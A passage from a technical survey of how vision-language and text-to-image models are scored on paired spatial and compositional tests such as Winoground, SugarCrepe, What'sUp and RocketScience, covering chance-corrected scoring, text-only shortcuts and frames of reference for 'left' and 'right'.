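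| | Group score (%) | Corrected (%) | GroupMatch (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | −11 | 60 | 20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | −8 | 67 | 34 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13 | −4 | 69.5 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 64 | 91.38 | 83 |

The previous best group score was 58.75%, which researchers reached by adjusting the prompts for GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. SigLIP-B16's 67% under the new rule is only 34% of the way from chance to perfect, while 58.75% on the group score is about 50% of the way. GPT-4.1 beat the old record by 11 points on the ordinary group score.

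Test-Time Matching goes further by training the model repeatedly on its own most confident answers:

1. The model scores every group in the test and chooses the assignment with the higher total.
2. For each group, the researchers calculate the margin, which is the difference between the two totals.
3. They keep the groups whose margin reaches a threshold, usually set so that 15% to 30% of groups qualify at first.
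4. They train the model on the chosen assignments for these groups, as if they were correct.
5. They lower the threshold and repeat the process with the updated model, until it covers at least 90% of the groups.

Lowering the confidence threshold over time is meant to let the model learn from fairly clean examples before doubtful ones, since confident answers are more often correct. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold instead, SigLIP-B16 didn't improve, because it had already fitted to all its answers, including the wrong ones, in the first round.

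With a falling threshold, SigLIP-B16 rose from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground and CLIP-B16 from 60% to 65.44%. Unlike the jump from 10.25% to 67%, these gains compare scores under the same scoring rule. The method also helps on tests with one image and several captions, where GroupMatch and the group score are identical. But it adapts the model to one test, with access to all of that test's images and captions. It also isn't entirely independent of the answer key, since Zhu and colleagues say they sometimes chose thresholds outside the usual range because these performed better.

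### Does the group score underestimate models?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do, because it imposes four conditions when finding the correct assignment requires only one. A model can have the information it needs to match the captions to the images and still fail because it scores one image higher with both captions.

The results for dual encoders support this. SigLIP-B16 chose the correct assignment in 268 of 400 groups. Random guessing would get about 200 right, and would rarely differ from that by more than 20. So its scores reflect some of the difference between the captions, even though its group score is below chance. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP encodes which color belongs to which object but doesn't use that information when it compares an image with a caption.

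However, part of the increase doesn't reflect ability, because SimpleMatch would also raise the expected group score of a model that guesses, from 16.67% to 50%. Correcting for chance reduces GPT-4.1's gain from 22 points to 19 and SigLIP-B16's from 57 to 42.

#### What a user can know

A more fundamental objection is that matching relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images. A tester knows this, but most users don't. A person who searches for "there is a mug in some grass" has one caption and a large collection of images. If the model prefers the photograph of grass in a mug for both captions, the search returns the wrong photograph, even though the model would have found the right one by elimination in a matching test.

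Zhu and colleagues partly address this by removing the groups. They had SigLIP-B16 match all 800 captions one to one with all 800 images, and it got 44.38% right. They compare this with its group score of 10.25%, but the first figure is a share of images and the second is a share of groups. A model that always found the right group and then guessed between its two captions would get 50% of the images right. The result is impressive as image search, but a model could achieve it without any sensitivity to word order.

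One kind of bias can be reduced without a second image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores a caption by the probability that a generative model would write it given the image. Common captions get a high probability with any image, so the paper divides the score by an estimate of how probable the caption is in general, or by a power of that estimate. The estimate can be made, for example, by showing the model images of random noise. This correction reduces the caption bonus much as GroupMatch does, and it improved results on Winoground. Unlike GroupMatch, it works for a user who has one photograph and wants to choose between captions.

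#### Did GPT-4.1 beat people?

GPT-4.1's 91.38% on Winoground is a GroupMatch result, while the 85.5% that Thrush and colleagues estimated for humans is a group score. The two are not directly comparable, because nobody used the one-to-one rule to correct the crowd workers' answers. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe 91.38% as the first result above human performance.

Thrush and colleagues' results imply that people would score at least 92.5% on GroupMatch, slightly more than GPT-4.1. Of the 400 groups, the workers passed the text score in 358, the image score in 354 and both in 342, so they passed at least one in 358 + 354 − 342 = 370 groups. Any group that passes either score must also pass GroupMatch.

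The true figure is a little higher. The workers failed every other score on the group about the child with the magnifying glass, but they preferred the correct photograph for the second caption, which is enough to pass GroupMatch. So GPT-4.1 came close to the crowd workers on GroupMatch but didn't beat them. On the ordinary group score, it was almost 16 points behind.

GroupMatch is the better test of whether a model's scores contain any information about how the words fit the picture. The group score is closer to what matters in ordinary use, where the model has to judge a pairing without knowing the alternatives. Reporting both, each with its chance level, would show how much of a model's failure comes from general preferences.

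### Why a second image matters

Many tests use one image and two captions, one right and one wrong, which avoids the question of how to score a group. The model has to choose the right caption, and chance is 50%. These tests are much easier to build on a large scale, because a program can alter an existing caption and no one has to find a second photograph. But the altered caption is always the wrong one, so anything that makes it look altered gives the answer away.

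*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how serious this was. Earlier tests made wrong captions by swapping or replacing words according to fixed rules, which led to sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues tried two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on 9 of 10 tasks.

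They then built a test, also called SugarCrepe, meant to remove the shortcut. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to make them fluent and sensible, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. The researchers used the two text-only models to balance the test. For every item where the right caption looked better by some amount, they kept one where the wrong caption looked better by about the same amount. On the final 7,512 items, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

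SugarCrepe also showed smaller gains from a popular training method, in which CLIP learns to reject altered captions. On swaps made by the old rules, CLIP scored 69% after ordinary training and 94% after training on the same images with swapped-word captions as well. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 71% and 76%. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to recognize the flaws in the altered captions.

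#### Balancing didn't remove every shortcut

SugarCrepe's right and wrong captions still differ detectably, because people wrote the right ones and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested SugarCrepe with models that had no access to the images. The best was a caption-writing model that they had trained further on the dataset the right captions come from. It averaged 82.4%, while CLIP, which uses the images, averaged 72.9%.

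One simple shortcut is caption length. In one part of SugarCrepe, the wrong caption adds something to the right one, so it is usually longer. Longer sentences tend to have a lower total probability, and a text-only language model that chose the more probable caption got 92% to 94% of these items right. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the log-probability by caption length, the model's accuracy fell to 52% for added attributes and 16% for added objects.

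The balancing worked only against the models that Hsieh and colleagues had used for it. Udandarao and colleagues found that the grammar checker averaged 52.7%, but two closely related models averaged about 68%, and a different language model averaged 79.5%. They concluded that filtering can't solve the problem, since another model can always pick up on differences the filter missed. They recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and using group scores like Winoground's.

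These text-only results are a better baseline for SugarCrepe than 50%. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) presents a model that rates how well a caption describes an image. Its larger version averages 88.7% on SugarCrepe, only about six points above the best text-only model. On items with an added object, it scores 86.9%, while the text-only model scores 97.8%. The clearest evidence that it uses the images is its score of 94.0% on swapped attributes, compared with 78.4% for the text-only model.

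Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, gave six generative models 500 questions about how people and objects in a photograph are related, such as a man and his pants. Guessing would give 33.3%. When Chodavarapu replaced every photograph with a plain gray image, the models still got between 66% and 95% right, because common knowledge often suggests the answer, such as that the man is wearing the pants. With one of the two prompts, all six models did better without the photographs than with them.

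Winoground prevents this kind of success, because a model that always prefers the more plausible caption gets a text score of 0%. The same preference can also hurt a model that does use the image, if it outweighs what the image shows. GroupMatch also protects against text-only shortcuts, because the preference adds the same amount to both totals.

### Winoground scores since 2023

The best group score in the original study was 14.5%. By late 2025, the best scores had reached 54.8% for open models (a version of Molmo-7B trained on difficult captions) and 69.75% for GPT-4.1. The table compares some recent results, in percent. Figures marked "at least" are minimum GroupMatch scores, calculated from the other three scores as they were for the crowd workers.

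| | How a single pairing gets its score | Text | Image | Group | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Thrush and colleagues) | Share of people who said yes | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | at least 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (Zhu and colleagues) | Probability of "yes" | – | – | 69.75 | 91.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (Bhattacharya) | Probability of "yes" or similarity | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 | at least 83.7 |
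| The same model with filtered relations | As above | 76.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | at least 82.0 |
| CLIP-FlanT5-XXL (Gomes and colleagues) | Probability of "yes" | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 | at least 71.3 |
| BEiTScore-L/14 (Gomes and colleagues) | Predicted human rating | 55.5 | 43.3 | 34.5 | at least 64.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L (Gomes and colleagues) | Similarity | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 | at least 32.8 |

All the model scores are continuous, so chance is 16.67% for the group score. Bhattacharya describes Qwen3-VL's score both as the similarity of two representations and as the probability of "yes", but chance is the same either way. The minimum GroupMatch scores can be far too low. CLIP ViT-L's is 32.8%, while Zhu and colleagues measured 60% for the smaller CLIP-B16.

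The gap between image and text scores has also narrowed. CLIP ViT-L's image score is 19 points below its text score, but the difference is 5.5 points for CLIP-FlanT5-XXL, 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL, and 1 point for the crowd workers. A general preference for one photograph therefore seems to lower the scores of the newer generative models much less.

Bhattacharya raised Qwen3-VL's group score from 62.8% to 66.0%, a gain of 13 groups out of 400. To do this, he used a program to extract relations from each caption, such as "dog, chasing, cat". The model picked out the relations it could see in the image, then used only these to decide whether the caption matched. The image score didn't change.

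To find out what the model relied on, Bhattacharya also altered the captions. Swapping subjects and objects lowered the group score from 62.8% to 43.0%, and hiding both lowered it to 22.3%. That last score is only slightly above the correct chance level of 16.67%, although it is more than three times the incorrect chance level of 6.3%.

BEiTScore has about 675 million parameters, far fewer than the generative models (CLIP-FlanT5-XXL has 11.5 billion). Unlike CLIP, it processes the image and the caption together. Gomes and colleagues trained it first to tell correct captions from altered ones and then to predict human ratings. Without the first stage, its group score fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, so training on altered captions seems to help on a test where text-only shortcuts don't work.

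The 2026 results in the table are for fairly small models, not the strongest ones. One obstacle to testing stronger models is that the usual scoring method needs the exact probability of "yes", which some companies don't provide. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 didn't offer these probabilities at the time of their study in September 2025. Researchers can still ask such a model for plain yes-or-no answers, where chance is 6.25%, or show it the whole group and ask it to match the captions, where chance is 50%. Neither kind of result is directly comparable with those in the table.

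## When does "A left of B" mean the same as "B right of A"?

The converse rewrite turns "the cup is to the left of the plate" into "the plate is to the right of the cup". Accepting one statement and rejecting the other is a contradiction only if the two mean the same thing. They do when both describe the picture as the viewer sees it, but they may not if one of the objects has its own left and right, if there are two cups, or if the cup is almost directly in front of the plate.

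### When the rewrite is exact

Two relations R and S are converses if R(A, B) holds exactly when S(B, A) does. "Parent of" and "child of" are converses, and "near" is its own converse.

Left and right qualify if positions in the image decide them. Let x(A) be the horizontal position of A's center, measured from the left edge of the image. Then:

- "A is left of B" means x(A) < x(B).
- "B is right of A" means x(B) > x(A).

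"A left of B" and "B right of A" express the same inequality between the horizontal positions of the two objects' centers, so no picture can make one true and the other false. If the horizontal positions are equal, both are false. Above and below work the same way with vertical positions.

"A left of B" and "B right of A" mean the same thing only if one symmetric rule covers both statements. Suppose a tester counts an object as left or right of another only if its center lies beyond the other's edge. On the horizontal axis, a table stretches from 20 to 80, with its center at 50, and a cup from 25 to 35, with its center at 30. The cup isn't left of the table, because 30 is not beyond the table's edge at 20. But the table is right of the cup, because 50 is beyond the cup's edge at 35, so the two statements are no longer equivalent. Requiring the same minimum distance between the centers in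 both statements avoids the problem.

### Whose left?

The meaning of "left" depends on the viewpoint, called the frame of reference. Levinson (1996) distinguishes three kinds of frame across the world's languages in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*. The table shows for which of them "A left of B" means the same as "B right of A".

| Frame | What fixes the direction | Example | Does the converse follow? |
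|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | A viewpoint, usually the speaker's | "From here, the ball is to the left of the tree" | Yes, if the viewpoint stays the same |
| Intrinsic | The reference object's own front and sides | "The ball is on the dog's left" | Not in general |
| Absolute | Fixed bearings | "The ball is north of the tree" | Yes |

*Perspective Taking and Ellipsis in Spatial Descriptions* (Levelt, 1996) gives an example in which the two descriptions are not equivalent. An ape and a bear stand side by side, facing opposite ways, so that each is on the other's right.

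The rewrite fails here because it changes the reference object. In the viewer's frame, both statements use the viewer's left and right. In the intrinsic frame, "the ape is left of the bear" uses the bear's left and right, while "the bear is right of the ape" uses the ape's. The rewrite is therefore safe only if the animals face the same direction.

The two statements can also differ in meaning when only one of the objects has a front, as with a dog and a ball. If the dog faces the viewer, its left side is on the right of the picture. A ball on that side is "to the left of the dog" in the dog's frame. The reversed statement, "the dog is to the right of the ball", makes the ball the reference object, and as Levelt points out, an object without a front has no left or right of its own. The reader has to use the viewer's frame, where the reversed statement is false. So someone could accept the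 first statement and reject the second without misjudging where either object is.

English wording doesn't always show whose left the speaker means. "On the dog's left" refers to the dog's own side, but "to the left of the dog" can mean the dog's left or the viewer's. People also differ in which frame they prefer. When Levelt asked 53 people to describe patterns of colored dots, 31 used the viewer's frame for all 14 of the patterns he analyzed, and 13 consistently described the turns as if they were moving through the pattern. Other people who tried to draw the patterns from the recordings usually succeeded with the first kind of description but tended to get the second kind wrong, because they assumed the viewer's frame.

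"Above" and "below" are less ambiguous than "left" and "right", because gravity gives everyone the same vertical. They can still become ambiguous when an object or the viewer is tilted. Levelt describes an experiment by Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin, who showed people scenes such as a ball near a tipped-over chair. People said "above" 76% of the time when it was correct only relative to gravity, 30% when it was correct only relative to the top of the reference object, and 1% when it was correct only relative to the viewer's orientation. Height in the image is therefore a poor guide to "above" if the camera was tilted.

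### In front of and behind

For an object without a front, English speakers use "in front of" for the side nearer to them. A cat in front of a tree is between the viewer and the tree, so the tree is behind the cat. Rewriting "A in front of B" as "B behind A" is as exact as the rewrite with left and right, but the relation depends on distance from the viewer, which a tester can't get from the image coordinates.

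Other languages have different conventions. Levinson reports that in Hausa, the sentence that translates as "the cat is in front of the tree" typically describes a cat on the far side of the tree. Tamil places "front" as English does but reverses left and right. Within each convention, converses such as "A left of B" and "B right of A" still mean the same thing, but the correct answers to individual questions change.

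For objects with fronts, a spatial sentence can be true while its converse is false. If a flamingo stands in front of a dog, the dog is behind the flamingo only if both face the same way. If they face each other, each is in front of the other. In *Spatial Language and Converseness*, Burigo, Coventry and colleagues (2016) showed 20 students pairs of objects in profile, such as two dogs, and asked them to rate how acceptable a sentence was from 1 to 9. True sentences with "in front of" or "behind" averaged 8.04 when the converse also held and 6.36 when it didn't. People therefore seem to take the converse into account even when nobody asks about it, and they rate some true descriptions as better than others.

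### Equivalent statements can still sound different

Even an exact rewrite changes the emphasis. *Figure and Ground in Language* (Talmy, 2000) calls the object that a sentence locates the Figure and the reference object the Ground. "The bike is near the house" is ordinary, but "the house is near the bike" sounds odd, because houses are large and stay put, which makes them better reference points. Similarly, "the TV antenna was above the house" and "the house was below the TV antenna" give the same information about position, but the first is much more natural.

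A model that scores captions partly by how plausible they sound may give the odder-sounding of two equivalent captions a lower score, even if it has identified the layout correctly. The difference in scores would then come from the wording. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing two objects of similar size that people move roughly equally often, such as a cup and a bowl.

### Which frame do vision-language models use?

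*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with COMFORT, a set of computer-generated scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10°. In one version, both objects are usually balls, so neither has a front. In the other, a basketball circles an object with a front, such as a car, a dog or a chair, while a person in the scene looks toward the right of the picture. The models answered questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" Some questions named no viewpoint, and others specified the camera's, the car's or the person's.

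When the question named no viewpoint, six of the nine models answered from the camera's, as English speakers usually do. The other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference. GPT-4o strongly favored the camera's viewpoint for left and right, but its answers for "behind" fit the car's own viewpoint about as well as the camera's.

The models couldn't switch frames on request. When asked to use the car's or the person's viewpoint, all nine scored around 50%, which is close to chance. With the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o scored 78.3% and the best model, InternLM-XComposer2, scored 85.6%. GPT-4o also followed the English convention when the questions were in Tamil or Hausa.

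Lee and colleagues measured consistency by swapping "left" and "right" without also swapping the objects, so they did not test the converse. For any position of the ball, the probabilities of "yes" to "left" and "yes" to "right" should add up to 1. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and random answers score 44.2. GPT-4o scored 14.2 with balls and 16.7 with cars. Both errors are much lower than random, although the paper's text describes the result as not significantly better.

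However, a model can score well on this measure even if its actual answers contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues first rescaled each model's probabilities to run from 0 to 1, which removes a general tendency to answer yes. GLaMM scored 13.7 with balls, slightly better than GPT-4o, but its accuracy was 47.2%, exactly what a model would get by answering yes to every question. It apparently answered yes both when asked if the ball was left of the other one and when asked if it was right of it, though its probabilities still rose and fell in roughly the right places.

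### Can text-to-image models follow a stated frame?

If a dog faces the viewer, "to the right of the dog in the picture" and "on the dog's own left" describe the same place. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark called FoR-T2I, which has 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, but one uses the viewer's frame throughout and the other uses the frame of an object in the scene for at least one relation. The two prompts are equivalent, as "A left of B" and "B right of A" are, but they differ in frame instead of in the order of the objects.

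Gu and colleagues tested 22 models in August 2026. An automatic judge checked whether each object was in the right place and whether the reference object faced the right way. The table gives average results.

| | Viewer's frame (%) | Object's frame (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Placement and orientation both correct | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| Placement correct | 55.1 | 31.8 |
| Orientation correct | 35.7 | 34.3 |
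| Left/right relation correct, frames agree | 66.0 | 60.6 |
| Left/right relation correct, frames are opposite | 68.5 | 18.8 |

All 22 models did worse with the object's frame than with the viewer's. GPT-Image-2 scored highest with the viewer's frame, at 68.2%, but fell to 38.2% with the object's. Seedream 5.0 scored highest with the object's frame, at 44.3%. The drop was largest when the two frames gave opposite directions. In those cases, 74.1% of the images in which the judge could find every object had the target on the side that would be correct in the viewer's frame.

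This looks like a failure to change frames, but orientation errors could also cause it, because the judge compares each object's position with the intended layout even if the reference object faces the wrong way. If a model drew the dog facing away from the viewer, with the ball correctly on the dog's left, the judge would mark both the placement and the orientation wrong.

GPT-Image-2's results on the simplest prompts, with one reference object and one target, show that this can't be the whole explanation. With the object's frame, the reference object faced the right way in 80.6% of images, but everything was correct in 50.9%. So in 29.7% of images, the orientation was right but the placement was wrong. With the viewer's frame, that figure was only 4.4%.

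The judge agreed with people on 87.1% of decisions in a sample of 120 pairs, and it counts unresolved images as wrong. These limitations make the absolute scores less certain, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap between prompts that describe the same picture.

*FoR-SALE* (2025), an earlier study, found a similar gap. GPT-4o's image generator was correct for 94.76% of descriptions from the camera's perspective and 24.35% of those from another object's. Rewriting the prompt to explain the change of frame helps only a little. When Gu and colleagues had a language model do this for 120 prompts, average accuracy across three image generators rose from 25.0% to 28.0%. It reached 29.2% when the same model also checked the generated images and kept only the rewrites that improved the layout.

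### When does a disagreement count as a contradiction?

A tester has to specify the frame of reference, the objects that the words refer to, and a margin for close cases before counting a disagreement as a contradiction.

The simplest way to fix the frame is to state it in both items. *GenSpace* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image generation, uses prompts that begin "From the camera's perspective". Using cups, balls and other objects without fronts also helps, because they have no left or right of their own to confuse with the viewer's. In principle, any viewpoint would work if both statements used it. If both use the dog's left and right, even when the ball is the reference object, they mean the same thing. But many models are bad at adopting a viewpoint like the dog's, so they might fail for reasons unrelated to the converse.

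If the wording doesn't specify the frame of reference, the tester should report the pair separately. *FoREST* (2025), a benchmark for language models, similarly distinguishes descriptions that fit several frames from those that fit only one.

The words must also refer to the same objects in both sentences. Suppose there is a cup on each side of a plate. A model might answer yes to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" based on the left cup, and no to "Is the plate to the right of the cup?" based on the right cup. Both answers are defensible. The picture should therefore contain only one object that fits each description, or the description should be more specific, such as "the red cup". FoR-T2I marks an image as wrong if it contains an extra copy of an object that the prompt asked for once. This avoids the ambiguity, but a low score can then reflect poor counting.

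Finally, the objects must be clearly separated in the direction being tested. If their centers are at almost the same position in that direction, a small error in locating them can reverse the verdict. If the objects overlap, people may disagree about whether either is to the left. A test can deal with this by requiring a minimum distance, or margin, between the centers. SpatialBench-UC also applies a margin rule before giving a verdict. The margin must be the same for both statements, or it will create new disagreements, as with the cup and the table.

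The sideways distance between the objects should also be large compared with the distance in depth. COMFORT counts a ball as "left" anywhere within 90° of exact left, so a ball that is mostly in front of the car and slightly to the left qualifies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people don't divide space so neatly and that the boundaries vary with the person and the situation, so a model that answers "no" in such a case may be using the word reasonably.

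With a photograph, the tester can check all of this before testing the model. A text-to-image model may draw two cups, or put the only cup directly in front of the plate, so the tester can't know whether a pair of prompts is usable until the model has generated the pictures.

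## Do models that read images answer paired spatial questions consistently?

On simple left/right pairs, the best models went from near-total failure in 2023 to human-level scores in 2025. Pairs that involve depth or a change of viewpoint remain harder. The early failures are easiest to see in photographs that researchers took for these tests, because the researchers could rule out most of the ambiguities in "left" and "right" beforehand.

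### The same objects in four arrangements

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, built a benchmark called What'sUp from 205 sets of four photographs of household objects. In about half of the sets, an object such as a mug is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, it is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another object on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod and moved only the objects, so the photographs in a set differ in little besides the objects' positions. "Left" always means the viewer's left.

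For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Kamath and colleagues reported item accuracy, as well as how often a model chose correctly for both photographs in an opposite pair, such as left and right, and for all four in a set. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| | Furniture: items | Pairs | Sets | Tabletop: items | Pairs | Sets |
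|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned on VQA v2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 | 37.7 | 21.1 | 0 |
| XVLM, fine-tuned on COCO | 41.7 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 42.4 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder | 25.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 25 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 25 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

People with graduate training in language processing answered correctly for all 100 photographs in a sample. The paper's headline scores, 56% for the fine-tuned BLIP and 99% for people, are averages over What'sUp and two easier tests with only two captions per image. On What'sUp alone, BLIP scored 47.8%. It nearly matched people on VQA v2, the dataset it was fine-tuned on.

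The pair scores are more informative than the item scores. CLIP was slightly above chance on single photographs but well below it on pairs, which suggests that it favored certain captions regardless of the photograph. On the tabletop photographs, the RoBERTa version got 25% of items and no pairs right, the same scores a model would get by always choosing the same preposition. Kamath and colleagues examined the errors and found that some models did always choose the same one or two prepositions.

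In the furniture sets, by contrast, BLIP usually got one pair right and the other wrong. Each set contains two pairs, on/under and left/right. BLIP's pair score was 44.2% and its set score was 1.9%, so it got exactly one pair right in about 85% of the sets. The paper doesn't report which one, but on/under seems more likely, since both halves of the benchmark include left/right and BLIP did much worse on the tabletop half.

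Kamath and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. Only about 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images from the web, use a preposition such as "under" or "left of" in its spatial sense. They also trained CLIP on captions paired with their opposites. The model learned to narrow the choice to the correct caption and its opposite, but not to tell which of the two was right.

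### Choosing between images as well as captions

What'sUp only asks models to choose a caption. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) combines tightly controlled images with Winoground's format of two images and two captions. It has 622 spatial items. For each one, a language model wrote a caption and a layout, an image generator drew the scene, and a second generator redrew it with the two objects swapped. In one item, a fire hydrant and a trash can change sides. Crowd workers then checked the results in four steps, and the benchmark kept only items that at least four out of five workers approved at every step.

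The table gives results on the spatial items, in percent.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 81.67 | 92.76 | 76.20 |
| GPT-4o | 89.07 | 50.48 | 46.78 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 52.57 | 15.43 | 9.81 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 91.8 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Idefics2 (8B) | 18.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| Idefics2, fine-tuned | 83.0 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.16 | 4.66 | 1.45 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 11.9 | 3.38 | 1.29 |

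CLIP's group score was 78.07% when the images differed in an object instead of a position, so the controlled format alone doesn't explain its failure. LLaVA's image score is harder to interpret because the model accepts only one image. The researchers stacked the two images vertically, and LLaVA may have failed to tell which was "first" and which was "second".

Fine-tuning used about 64,000 examples from the same automated pipeline, nearly 7,000 of them spatial. It greatly improved Idefics2, a generative model, but did not improve CLIP. This difference fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's text encoder often fails to encode which object is on the left, although the two models also differ in size and training. Part of Idefics2's gain may be specific to this style of image and question, since its score on What'sUp rose only from 68.0% to 74.4%.

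#### Models that reason before answering

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025) returned to real photographs. Its benchmark, RocketScience, has 482 contrastive image-text pairs, with new photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. Many of the left/right items pair a photograph with its mirror image because some objects are too heavy to move.

A generative model answers four separate questions about each group. Two show an image and ask which caption fits, and two give a caption and ask which image fits. The model passes the group if all four answers are right. The table gives group scores in percent.

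| | Left/right | Depth | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 89 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 76 | 83 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 77 | 42 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 44 | 39 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, told to reason first | 53 | 21 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 11 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

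A model that guesses on four separate two-way questions passes 6.25% of groups (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did better than that overall, though GPT-4o barely did so on left and right. Hoehing and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning perform no better than guessing, but they put chance at 17%, which is the chance level for models that give each pairing a similarity score.

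Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse than guessing, which suggests a fixed preference for one option position. In each group, the first option is correct for half of the questions and the second for the other half, so a model that always picks the first option fails every group.

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick more than doubled their scores when the prompt told them to reason first. This is better evidence of the effect of reasoning than comparing o4-mini with GPT-4o, because those are different models. To check whether GPT-4o simply couldn't find the objects, Hoehing and colleagues also asked it for the coordinates of both objects in the left/right photographs. The coordinates were in the correct order 96.1% of the time when the object named first was on the left and 90.6% when it was on the right. If errors on the two photographs were independent, GPT-4o would place the objects correctly in both about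 87% of the time, yet it passed only 8% of the groups. It could locate the objects but usually failed to use their locations to choose correctly.

### Does the verdict change when the relation does?

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* used a simpler test. The model receives a photograph and a true statement about it, such as that a car is left of a truck, and answers "TRUE" or "FALSE". It then receives the same statement with the relation inverted, so its answer should change.

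LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its verdict for 1.2% of the statements and Qwen-VL-chat for 3.1%. Both were biased toward agreement. On a separate set of plainly false statements, such as one that put a couch above a teddy bear, they answered "TRUE" 78% and 75% of the time. Rewording the instructions, including asking the models to reason step by step, didn't reliably help.

The dual encoders CLIP and SigLIP scored 57.1% and 68.2% on the inversion test, which counts changes of verdict whether or not the verdicts are correct. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the generative models, because an encoder picks whichever text is more similar to the image, so it can't accept both. The samples were also small, and CLIP's 95% confidence interval runs from 44.1% to 69.4%, so its result could be due to chance.

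LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1.2% is also weak evidence of how the model would do with a different question format. When Song and colleagues asked it to choose between relations instead of judging a statement, it got both questions right in 75.15% of role reversals on What'sUp. The photographs and pairs were different, but the gap is so large that the true-or-false format probably accounts for much of it, since a model with a strong tendency to agree will often accept a false statement even when it can identify the correct relation.

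### Location swaps and role reversals in ten models

Song and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests in September 2026. They asked ten open models questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and then swapped the two objects either in the picture (a location swap) or in the question (a role reversal). The paper reports a "consistency" score for each kind of swap, which is the share of pairs where the model answered both versions correctly.

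The first set of pictures showed two or three colored shapes on a white background. Both versions of InternVL3.5, both versions of Qwen3-VL, and Pixtral made no mistakes on these. The five LLaVA models got between 90.8% and 99.2% of single questions right. No model was perfect on the second set, What'sUp. The table gives those results in percent.

| | Item accuracy | Both right, role reversal | Both right, location swap |
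|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32 | 94.30 | 92.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94.72 | 92.22 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31 | 89.17 | 88.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.60 | 89.36 | 86.53 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 89.15 | 83.51 | 78.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 88.97 | 83.09 | 76.50 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85 | 81.03 | 78.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 88.85 | 83.53 | 77.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.35 | 75.15 | 72.57 |
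| Pixtral-12B | 84.49 | 72.88 | 70.33 |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 88.85% of single questions correctly but passed only 81.03% of role-reversal pairs and 78.31% of location-swap pairs. Some drop is unavoidable because one mistake fails a pair, but the pair scores also separate the models more clearly. The best and worst models are 12 points apart on single questions and 22 points apart on location swaps.

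Pixtral had a perfect score on the colored shapes but the lowest scores of all on the photographs, so a high score on a synthetic test doesn't guarantee a high score on photographs. What'sUp also includes relations that the shapes don't test, such as "behind", so the two tests differ in more than the type of image.

#### Descriptions instead of pictures

Song and colleagues also replaced each picture with a written description that stated where the objects were. They gave the description to the vision-language model, along with a blank image, and to the language model it was built from. This version of the test doesn't require the models to interpret a picture, so any remaining errors must come from how they handle the words. The table compares three models on What'sUp, in percent.

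| | Input | Item accuracy | Role reversal | Location swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
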